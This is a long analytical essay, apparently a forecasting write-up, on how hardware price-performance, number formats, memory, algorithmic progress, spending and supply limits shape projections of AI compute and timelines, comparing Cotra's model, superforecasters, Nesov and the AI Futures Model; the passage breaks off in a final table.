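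New number formats take time to deliver gains because developers adopt them slowly. Earlier ones took three to four years to spread in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia introduced its 4-bit floating-point format with Blackwell, which began shipping around the end of 2024, so on the same schedule developers would still be adopting it in 2028.

There is little room left to reduce precision below 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and chips make it usable by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, which raises the average size to about 4.5 bits per number. Going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two more halvings. If each doubled the speed, together they would provide a fourfold gain, equal to 3.4 years of progress at 1.7 years per doubling.

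Even a fourfold gain is optimistic. Researchers have trained models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) take only three values, but a coarser format often needs a larger model to make up for the lost precision. If going from 4 bits to 2 required 1.5 times as many weights, the net gain would be 1.3-fold instead of twofold. Precision can be reduced less during training than when running a finished model, because training makes many tiny adjustments that a coarse format rounds away.

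### Specialised circuits

An ordinary core fetches an instruction and two numbers for each multiplication. A tensor core can multiply two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers, which takes 64 multiplications, with one instruction and 32 input numbers, because it uses each number four times. Multiplying two n × n blocks takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² inputs, so larger blocks need fewer fetches per multiplication.

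*Transformative AI and Compute* uses a distinction from Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. Some programs are in a "fast lane" because enough people run the same calculation to pay for a chip designed around it. Other programs are in a "slow lane" and must run on general-purpose processors. Bitcoin mining is an extreme case of the fast lane. It repeats one fixed calculation, and chips that do nothing else are orders of magnitude more efficient than ordinary processors.

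AI also gains from specialised chips, but developers keep changing the calculations those chips have to run. In 2021, when AI had no equivalent of the Bitcoin chip, *Transformative AI and Compute* suggested that AI hardware could still improve by orders of magnitude if developers settled on one kind of system. Some start-ups now build the weights of a particular model into the silicon. Such a chip runs that model very efficiently, but at the current pace of development the model may be outdated within months.

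The H100's transistor count gives a rough limit on the gain from specialisation. For each 16-bit operation per cycle, the chip has about 31 times as many transistors as a bare multiplier needs. A chip made only of multipliers would therefore be about 31 times as fast, a gain of five doublings, but it would be useless without memory or a way to receive instructions. Given that limit, Cotra's estimate of a threefold gain from spending less of the chip's cost on moving data looks reasonable, while a tenfold gain seems optimistic.

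### Several chips in one package

Manufacturers increasingly build a processor from several small chips instead of one large one, mainly because small chips are less likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, the share of chips without one is roughly

**e^(−area × defects per unit area)**

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 45 percent of 8-square-centimetre chips would have no defects. Splitting the same design into four 2-square-centimetre chips raises this to 82 percent, so each wafer yields 1.8 times as much working silicon. Real savings are smaller, because manufacturers already sell GPUs with the faulty cores switched off, and joining the smaller chips costs money.

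Halving the pieces again would raise the share only to 90 percent, so most of this gain can't be repeated. Packaging also lets designers put memory and connections on an older, cheaper node. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, so it gains little from the newest node.

Stacking chips on top of each other raises speed per package much more than speed per dollar. The technique is already used in AMD's MI300X, which places arithmetic chips on top of others, and in high-bandwidth memory. It shortens the distance that data has to travel, because spreading a circuit over four layers quarters its footprint and halves its width. But four layers still need about four times as much processed silicon as one, plus the bonding, so stacking does little to reduce the cost of a transistor. It also concentrates heat. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, and a stack of four would give off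 about 340.

Epoch AI collected figures for more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that each year the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold and their hardware cost doubled. Performance per dollar for whole machines therefore grew only about 1.25-fold a year, doubling roughly every three years. Both rates are rounded, and a small error in either would noticeably change this result. Even so, a forecaster who counts every improvement in the chip should also count the networking that connects it to thousands of others.

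### Memory and the links between chips

To produce each word or part of a word, a language model has to read its weights from memory, and the chip's arithmetic units often sit idle while this happens. Faster memory can therefore speed up inference (running a trained model) even if the chip's peak number of operations per second does not increase.

One option is to keep all the weights in SRAM on the processor, but this takes a lot of silicon. A model with a trillion weights of 4 bits each takes up 4 × 10¹² bits. At 38 million bits per square millimetre, the best density at the newest nodes, it would need about 105,000 square millimetres, or around 130 of the largest chips that a factory can make. Companies sell SRAM-based processors that are very fast, but further gains depend on SRAM, the part of the chip that has shrunk least.

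AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, need even more memory because a model stores intermediate results for everything it has read in a session. According to SemiAnalysis, long sessions take up so much high-bandwidth memory that operators have to move some of this data to slower memory or to disks, which is hard to do efficiently.

Peak speed does not account for memory or communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes both. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, published by Epoch AI on 18 November 2026) combined this index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling every 5.5 months and every 8.7 months, respectively.

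Most of that growth comes from companies buying more chips. The relevant number for price-performance is the ratio of the two figures, which shows that the average unit of 8-bit computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. If the speed a dollar buys also rose by the usual 49 percent, a dollar would have bought 2.6 times as much agent capacity as a year earlier. At that rate, capacity per dollar would double in under nine months, far faster than any measured trend in price-performance. This is only an illustration, because the 49 percent comes from earlier years, before the memory shortage of 2026.

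Better memory speeds up inference only until the arithmetic units are busy all the time. After that, inference can speed up no faster than the peak does. A workload that achieves 10 percent of peak speed can gain at most tenfold, which it would use up in about four years at 1.8-fold a year. The finding also covers only a single year. Training already makes better use of the arithmetic units, so it would gain less.

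### Cheaper production of settled designs

A $20 billion factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month adds almost $6,700 to the cost of each wafer if it stays useful for five years, but only about $2,200 if it stays useful for 15. Spreading research costs over more years saves money in the same way. These savings come only when designs stop changing, so they make a slowdown less severe but can't do much to speed up growth in a fast scenario.

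Nvidia's accounts suggest that Cotra's economic factors are generous. Two of the three together lower the price of a chip fourfold. In the year to January 2024, production took about 27 cents of each dollar of Nvidia's sales and research took about 15. Eliminating both costs while keeping the same profit on each chip would cut prices only 1.7-fold. A fourfold cut would bring the price down to roughly what Nvidia paid to have its chips made. Competition could conceivably achieve that, but mostly by reducing profits.

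Cheaper hardware also does not reduce the electricity bill, which adds 24 to 55 cents to each dollar spent on current chips. If hardware became eight times cheaper per operation and energy use stayed the same, the total cost of an operation would fall only 2.3- to 3.4-fold.

### Faster programs on the same chip

Koomey expects gains at the "top of the computing stack" and cites a 2020 paper in *Science* by Charles Leiserson and six co-authors. They use "top" to mean software, algorithms and the design of the hardware that runs them. In their best-known example, they multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on the same computer with a series of improved programs, the last of which was more than 60,000 times as fast as the first.

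One of the co-authors went through a similar exercise in a university lecture, Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*. These are the first five versions:

| Program | Running time (seconds) | Speed relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C, with the loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with compiler optimisation | 55 | 385 |

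Every version performs the same 137 billion operations. Changing the order of the loops makes the program read numbers stored next to each other in memory, so the processor spends less time waiting. The fifth version still reaches only 0.3 percent of the computer's peak speed, and later versions can gain much more by using all the processor's cores. But no program can exceed the peak, which is about 128,000 times the speed of the Python version.

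AI developers have already made most of the gains available from better programming. Large training runs reach a third to a half of the hardware's peak speed, so perfect programming would make them only two to three times as fast. Ordinary software could gain much more, because nobody has tuned it so carefully.

### Algorithmic progress

Better AI algorithms have a larger effect because they reduce the number of operations a model needs. Estimates put this reduction at around threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Progress was slower in image recognition, an older field. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the computation needed to reach a fixed score there halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold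 reduction a year.

Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that this would stop after one to five orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* understandably treats this as her big mistake. Progress of threefold a year gives a gain of more than 700-fold in six years, compared with four- to eightfold at her rates. At threefold a year, progress passes one order of magnitude in just over two years and five in about ten and a half.

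Inference has improved at a similar pace. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected what it cost to run language models on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025, and fitted

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t**

where t is time, so that β₂ measures how quickly the price falls for a given score. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, it fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate software from everything else, they then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps the mark-up on these low, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. About threefold a year remained.

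The rates behind this average vary widely. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold a year. For software engineering, the data covered only 19 models and were compatible with no progress.

Dividing by hardware prices also works only if the hardware trend is right. If chips improve faster at inference than their price per operation suggests, as Li's index indicates, some of the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms came from hardware. An uncounted hardware gain of 1.8-fold a year would leave 1.7-fold for software. The two studies cover different periods, so this calculation illustrates the risk of double counting but is not a corrected estimate.

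### Whether software gains depend on scale

The 2025 study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments on small models and a survey of other research accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest appeared only when the researchers extrapolated to very large training runs, where the study found the Transformer has a larger advantage. For small models, then, algorithms improved at most 1.5-fold a year, no faster than hardware.

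If that is right, software progress depends partly on hardware progress. Suppose the advantage of new methods doubles each time training runs grow tenfold. With runs growing fivefold a year, as they do now, the advantage grows 1.6-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing and runs became larger only because chips became cheaper, it would grow 1.13-fold a year in a fast hardware scenario and 1.05-fold in a slow one. A forecaster who expects slow hardware progress and flat budgets should therefore expect somewhat slower software progress too.

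Some evidence suggests that software progress has sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute kept growing at about fivefold a year, so something other than larger training runs must have made the difference. Better training methods are an obvious candidate, but reasoning models also perform many more operations for each answer, so some of the improvement comes from using more hardware.

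The newest results fit either explanation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 points in November, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. They note that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but that this is only one data point.

Software must also have a limit, and it may be very distant. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts it about 12 orders of magnitude away. The estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. Forethought assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10²⁹ operations, five orders of magnitude more. Brains also learn from mediocre data with algorithms that evolution found by trial and error, and improving on both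 might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

At threefold a year, 12 orders of magnitude would last about 25 years, and the full range of 9 to 15 would last 19 to 31 years. The estimate of 12 is very uncertain and comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note. It assumes that an operation in GPT-6 is worth as much as one in a brain, and more than half of it comes from guesses about how far algorithms could surpass brains. But the same note estimates that conventional chips can improve by only about two more orders of magnitude, so software could have more room to improve than hardware even if the software estimate is far too high.

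### Adding software to a hardware projection

When two gains multiply, their doubling times combine as

**1 / effective doubling time = 1 / hardware doubling time + 1 / software doubling time**

Software that improves threefold a year has a doubling time of 7.6 months, and hardware that improves 49 percent a year has a doubling time of 20.9 months. Together they double effective compute every 5.6 months for a constant budget. If the hardware doubling time is instead the superforecasters' 4.1 years, effective compute doubles every 6.6 months. The table gives the doubling time of effective compute, in months.

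| Yearly software gain | Hardware doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 30 | 49 |
| 1.5-fold | 10.3 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 6-fold | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

When software improves rapidly, the fast and slow hardware scenarios have almost the same doubling time. After ten years, however, the fast scenario is still about ten times ahead, whatever happens to software. The slow scenario then needs less than two more years to reach the fast scenario's ten-year level with a threefold software gain, and almost 14 without one.

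### Which gains belong in a forecast

The best reason to leave these gains out is that they are hard to predict. Imec can publish a projected gate spacing for 2038, but no roadmap shows what the next idea as good as the tensor core will be. Most of the hardware gains can also be made only once or a few times.

Double counting is harder to notice. Someone who measures hardware by its 4-bit speed and then adds a software estimate based on falling inference prices may count the switch to 4 bits twice. Cotra's list also has a small overlap, because specialisation appears under both chip design and the last economic factor.

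The argument for counting gains that do not come from smaller transistors is that they have continued for a long time, and leaving them out has made forecasts badly wrong. A 2016 forecast based on transistors and clock speed would have missed more than half of the doublings between the P100 and the H100. The price of a given level of AI performance is now falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power if current trends continue, but it also expects efficiency to improve fast enough that small, cheap models will soon match today's best.

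If transistors contribute imec's 3.2-fold gain, shorter number formats the full fourfold, and more efficient data movement Cotra's threefold, the known hardware gains multiply to about 38-fold, or 5.3 doublings. That would sustain a 1.7-year doubling time for nine years, a 2.5-year doubling time for 13 years, and a 4.1-year doubling time for almost 22 years. All three inputs are somewhat generous, but lower profit margins could add about one more doubling.

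A fast scenario that runs past the mid-2030s therefore needs hardware gains that nobody can yet name. Such gains may still appear, since a similar list from 2015 would probably have left out tensor cores and 4-bit arithmetic. Measured price-performance already includes the design improvements made in the years it covers. Extending the 1.7-year trend to 2050 assumes that new ideas will keep replacing the old ones as they run out, so adding a further allowance for better chip design would count those gains twice.

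## How the choice of doubling time changes an AI forecast

In 2023, in the only direct comparison of its kind, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model of AI timelines. With Cotra's own inputs, the chance that a developer could afford enough computation for transformative AI by 2050 was about 46 percent. With the superforecasters' inputs, it fell to about 20 percent. Slower hardware progress explains less than half of the fall.

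### Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs

Transformative AI, in Cotra's report, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model starts with the number of operations it would take to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knows that number, so she spread her probability over many orders of magnitude. She based the spread on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation all brains performed over the course of evolution. She then projected what a developer could afford each year:

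**affordable compute = spending on one training run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020**

The probability for a given year is the share of Cotra's distribution at or below the affordable amount. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar kept the distribution and replaced the three factors on the right. In the table, Cotra's starting values are for 2025 and the superforecasters' are for 2024. The last column shows how many times higher each difference makes Cotra's 2050 figure than theirs, assuming constant growth.

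| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Gap by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.4-fold |
| Doubling time of operations per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 13-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | 29-fold |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 120-fold |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | Favours the superforecasters |

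The four gaps multiply to about 230,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Spending accounts for two-thirds of those orders of magnitude, and the doubling time of price-performance accounts for a fifth. Cotra capped spending at 1 percent of the largest economy's output, which would roughly halve the total gap. If every order of magnitude lowered the probability equally, the slower doubling of price-performance would explain about 5 of the 26 percentage points. The real share is probably a little higher, because the superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress offset some of the fall.

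The two sides disagreed so much about spending because they estimated it differently. Cotra asked what a company would pay if it believed it could build a transformative system, and arrived at about $100 billion for a final training run in 2040. Many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years.

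| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% |

The median inputs imply transformative AI in about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar treat the range from 7 to 32 percent as a 90 percent interval. It is probably wider than a true 90 percent interval, because each end requires the forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms all to be extreme in the same direction. Even so, the top of the range is well below Cotra's 46 percent.

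The model's probabilities change fairly little when its inputs change, because the distribution of computing requirements is so wide. The tournament's experts gave inputs about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did, yet the two groups' median inputs produced similar probabilities. If transformative AI needs relatively little computation, it could arrive very soon even under the superforecasters' inputs.

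The superforecasters did not endorse any of these results. With their inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 percent. Part of the difference could come from the survey's definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15 percent in a year. The superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a comparable degree, which is still far below 35 percent. Their comments also suggest they would have rejected several of the model's assumptions. The 20 percent figure therefore shows how Cotra's model responds to slower growth, but is little evidence of what the superforecasters believed.

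### The same inputs in 2026

The superforecasters' spending forecast has held up even worse than their price forecast. If the largest training run cost $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubled every 8.4 years, it would reach about $300 million in 2050. Developers have probably already spent more than that on a single run. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimates that the leading models trained in 2024 used about 100,000 H100s each, in systems that cost $4 billion to $5 billion. If such a system lasts four years, three and a half months of use costs about $330 million.

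Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 looks about right by the same arithmetic. Nesov puts the cost of OpenAI's 2026 system in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $28 billion, so three and a half months of its use is worth about $1.8 billion. But Cotra expected spending to double only every 2.5 years after 2025, and it is growing much faster. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

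Her date was too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts of Cotra and Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. The two had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, a 2023 extension of Cotra's that includes AI speeding up AI research. This moved the model's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost everything people can, from the early 2040s to 2030.

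The blogger Nostalgebraist had criticised Cotra's model for depending almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption hardly mattered. That reply works only if the short timelines are right. If AGI takes until 2050, much of the criticism applies again, because the model then relies on 25 more years of chips getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also criticised Cotra for using a single doubling time for price-performance instead of a range that could change over time, which made the model's results look more certain than they were.

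### Better chips are the smaller part of compute growth

Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Dividing one by the other leaves about 1.7-fold for spending. Measured in logarithms, better chips supply less than half of the growth:

**share of growth from better chips = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 44 percent**

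The same calculation gives 25 percent for the training compute of leading language models, which grows fivefold a year. Across notable models, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to larger budgets.

The 1.7-fold figure is only approximate because the two series cover different periods. The capacity series starts in 2024, so it leaves out 2023, when capacity grew about sixfold. The price-performance series runs from 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, chip spending rose about fifteenfold, or 2.7-fold a year, which would reduce the share from better chips to 29 percent. The price-performance series also adjusts for inflation and for the number of bits per operation, so dividing one series by the other mixes slightly different units.

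Growth in capacity may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. Other suppliers show no sign of a lull. The computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

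Training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If training compute grows fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs doubles each year. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI expected that developers could keep this up for only one or two more years by devoting more of their chips to training. Once they run out of chips to reassign, training compute can grow no faster than their total capacity, and the share of growth that comes from better chips rises from a quarter towards 44 percent. If spending also stops rising, that share becomes 100 percent.

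### What happens when spending stops rising

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* is about that last stage. The largest training systems became about 160 times as fast between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times as fast each year. Their cost rose about 2.35-fold a year, and their price-performance improved about 1.4-fold a year. If costs keep rising at that rate, a leading system will cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Nobody is likely to pay the 2030 price unless AI has become enormously profitable by then.

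If the $140 billion systems are built and spending then levels off, growth falls from 3.55-fold a year to the 1.4-fold that cheaper chips provide. Training systems will be about 2,000 times as fast in 2028 as they were in 2022. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold gain takes about 22 years, until roughly 2050.

The hardware doubling time matters far more after such a slowdown than before it. The table shows how many years a 2,000-fold gain takes at different rates of spending growth. The middle column assumes that spending grows 3 percent a year, the rate at which Cotra expected the largest economy to grow.

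| Doubling time of price-performance | Spending grows 2.35-fold a year | Spending grows 3% a year | Spending is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 6.0 | 17 | 19 |
| 2.5 years | 6.7 | 25 | 27 |
| 4.1 years | 7.4 | 38 | 45 |

Choosing the slow hardware scenario over the fast one adds less than a year and a half to the forecast while budgets are growing quickly, but 26 years if budgets are flat. The dispute about doubling times therefore matters little to someone who expects AGI by 2030, but a forecast of AGI after 2040 depends on which doubling time is right.

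Nesov's 2028 system would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s. The largest data centre in late 2026 has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would pass 15 million H100s near the end of 2028. Hyperion's schedule is slower than that, so the slowdown could start from a lower level than Nesov assumed. However, developers can combine several sites for one training run.

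The commercial evidence has moved in the opposite direction. Nesov's slowdown depends on AI falling short of transformative commercial success by about 2029. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group expects growth to slow soon and estimates the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year. Even half that growth would support much larger training systems than investors could justify solely on the hope of future revenue.

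Commenters on Nesov's essay thought the slowdown would be milder. One estimated growth from physical quantities instead of spending, multiplying the speed of each square millimetre of chip by the area that factories produce and by the share that goes into the largest training run. After 2028, this commenter expected chips to become 1.2 times as fast per unit of area each year and factories to produce 1.3 times as much area. At the combined rate of 1.56-fold growth a year, the next 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years. But if total spending on chips is flat, factories can sell 30 percent more area each year only if the price per unit of area falls by almost a quarter each year, which seems unlikely to last while wafers are getting more expensive.

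Lower profit margins could bring a one-time saving. Nesov estimates that eliminating the avoidable margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60 percent, which would save less than three of the 22 years. If the cut came before 2029, it would mostly make the boom faster and the later slowdown more noticeable.

### Hardware progress also depends on spending

Another reader replied that Nesov's slowdown was too gentle. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if sales stop growing, research budgets will too, and price-performance may not keep improving 1.4-fold a year.

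The pattern that Bloom and his co-authors found suggests that each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last if budgets stayed flat. Starting from growth of 1.4-fold a year, the 11 doublings in a 2,000-fold gain would then take about 47 years instead of 22. A forecaster who starts with fast hardware progress but assumes flat budgets would therefore end up with a slow scenario.

The evidence on whether progress follows spending or time is mixed. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which compared a steady fall in cost over time with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Both fitted well, but Wright's law fitted slightly better. In the same discussion, someone analyzed the growth of transistor counts up to 2010 and found that calendar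 time fitted slightly better than cumulative investment.

These comparisons can't show whether progress depends on investment or on time, because production and investment grew exponentially for most of the period. When both grow at a steady rate, the two theories predict almost the same progress. They predict different results only when investment stops growing, which is the case in dispute.

The effect may be smaller than the 47-year calculation suggests. New chip technologies take many years to reach the market, so research funded by the current boom could keep prices falling into the 2030s. Sales of phones and other products would also continue to pay for some transistor research. Still, it seems a mistake to assume that spending stays flat while hardware keeps improving at the same rate for more than about a decade, without explaining who pays for the research.

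### Supply limits come before physical limits

Money, power and factory capacity could all slow growth within about eight years, in addition to the current shortages of chip components. The table compares rough dates for these limits with the dates that earlier calculations gave for the physical limits.

| Limit | When it may slow growth |
|---|---|
| Packaging, memory and advanced wafers | 2025 onwards |
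| Cash that the largest buyers generate themselves | 2026 |
| Cost of a single training system | 2028–2030 |
| Number of advanced chip factories | 2028–2031 |
| Electricity supply | Early 2030s |
| Energy efficiency of conventional chips | About 2037–2048 |
| Cotra's ceiling on price-performance | 2054 or later |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can still borrow or draw on savings, so this isn't a hard limit, but from then on growth depends more on lenders. Purchases of AI chips were running at about $240 billion a year at the end of 2025. If they grew 1.7-fold a year, they would reach $3.4 trillion a year by the end of 2030, excluding buildings and electricity. That is roughly 3 percent of the world's current economic output. At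 the same growth rate, they would reach almost $10 trillion two years later.

**Factories.** A commenter on Nesov's essay estimated in 2025 that AI used 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced production, and that the chip area AI used was growing 1.65-fold a year. At that rate, AI would need all of that production by 2030 or 2031 if TSMC added no capacity. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. The 2028 date looks more realistic, because other customers won't give up all their chips and 3 nm wafers were already scarce in 2026.

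New AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency about 1.4-fold, so the electricity needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. If it used 30 gigawatts then and its total use kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would need about 300 gigawatts in 2030, more than half of average electricity use in the United States. In 2034 it would need as much as the whole world uses now. Starting from 60 gigawatts instead would bring these dates forward by only 14 months. A shortage of power would therefore end the current trend years before conventional chips reached their efficiency limit.

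Larger projects also take longer to build. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about half a year, but needs one to two years to build a data centre, two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five years for a new advanced chip factory. The wait grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale. Investors want to see what the last project earned before they pay for the next, so longer waits delay each later project. On this basis, Epoch AI expects OpenAI to have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2035, compared with 2030 if the trend were simply extended.

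The size of the delay, five years, is less certain than the direction of the effect. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so adding a year for each would delay the result by only about two years if the delays did not accumulate. The same article elsewhere implies that lead times grow by eight months for each tenfold increase, and says that four months is also plausible. Builders can sometimes move much faster. The first phase of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, took 122 days. OpenAI's spending has since tripled in a year, more than the 2.2-fold growth the projection assumed, so longer lead times had not visibly slowed it by 2026.

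Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic and forecasts exponential growth in computing, investment and energy until 2030, though growth could still slow soon afterwards. The supply limits are all softer than the physical ones, since a company can build another power station but cannot change the Landauer minimum. Supply limits nevertheless determine what happens over the next decade, while physical limits mainly affect how much growth cheaper chips can sustain once spending levels off.

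### Hardware assumptions in current timeline models

Early forecasts of human-level AI depended almost entirely on hardware. Researchers estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and worked out when computers would match it. Ray Kurzweil used this method in 1999 to predict human-level AI by 2029. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that such forecasts have held up surprisingly well, but in most of its simulations more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

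The model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate the effective compute this requires, the model originally extended a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on coding tasks.

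In the AI Futures Model, more computing power allows larger training runs and more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The model assumes diminishing returns to experiments. A commenter's summary gives an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as much computing power for experiments counts as only about 4.5 times as much (10^0.65). Research progress also depends on coding labour and on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments.

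The model takes as input a projection of the leading developer's computing power, which grows more slowly in later years. It has no separate setting for the price-performance of chips. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for a milestone similar to the automated coder became about five years later. Slower growth in computing power and staff together accounted for about one of those years, and including the computing power needed for experiments added roughly another. A more cautious estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research accounted for about two.

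Changes since then have had little to do with hardware. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and another's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than expected. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its projections of computing power were rough and unchanged since December 2025, although one of the forecasters now expected more investment.

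Other forecasts share these assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the AI Futures Project, projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027. It also projects that the leading company's share will grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's computing power will grow about 3.4-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* relies heavily on this forecast and extends it to 2031.

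Slow hardware progress has a larger effect if the automated coder arrives late. When a developer changed the AI Futures Model's settings so that the automated coder arrived in January 2040, superintelligence followed a little over four years later. A reader had used different settings and got an earlier arrival, with a gap of 2.7 years. The developer attributed most of the difference to slower growth in computing power by 2040, but noted that another part of the model might also contribute. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. The AI Futures Project says that if this were included, the transition from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts would be quite unlikely to take five years or more.

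### Whether software progress needs more chips

How much the hardware doubling time matters depends heavily on whether algorithms can keep improving without more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes they cannot. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

The paper supports this with data from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope is about the same for both. This shows that larger training runs produce longer time horizons, but it doesn't show that researchers would find fewer improvements with less computing power, which is the assumption that matters here.

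To see how much the choice of doubling time matters, suppose a milestone is four years away if the leading developer's computing power keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The table gives the wait in years under other assumptions. In the last two columns, the developer's spending stops growing immediately, so its computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper.

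| Software progress | Spending rises, fast hardware | Spending rises, slow hardware | Flat spending, fast hardware | Flat spending, slow hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of computing power | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
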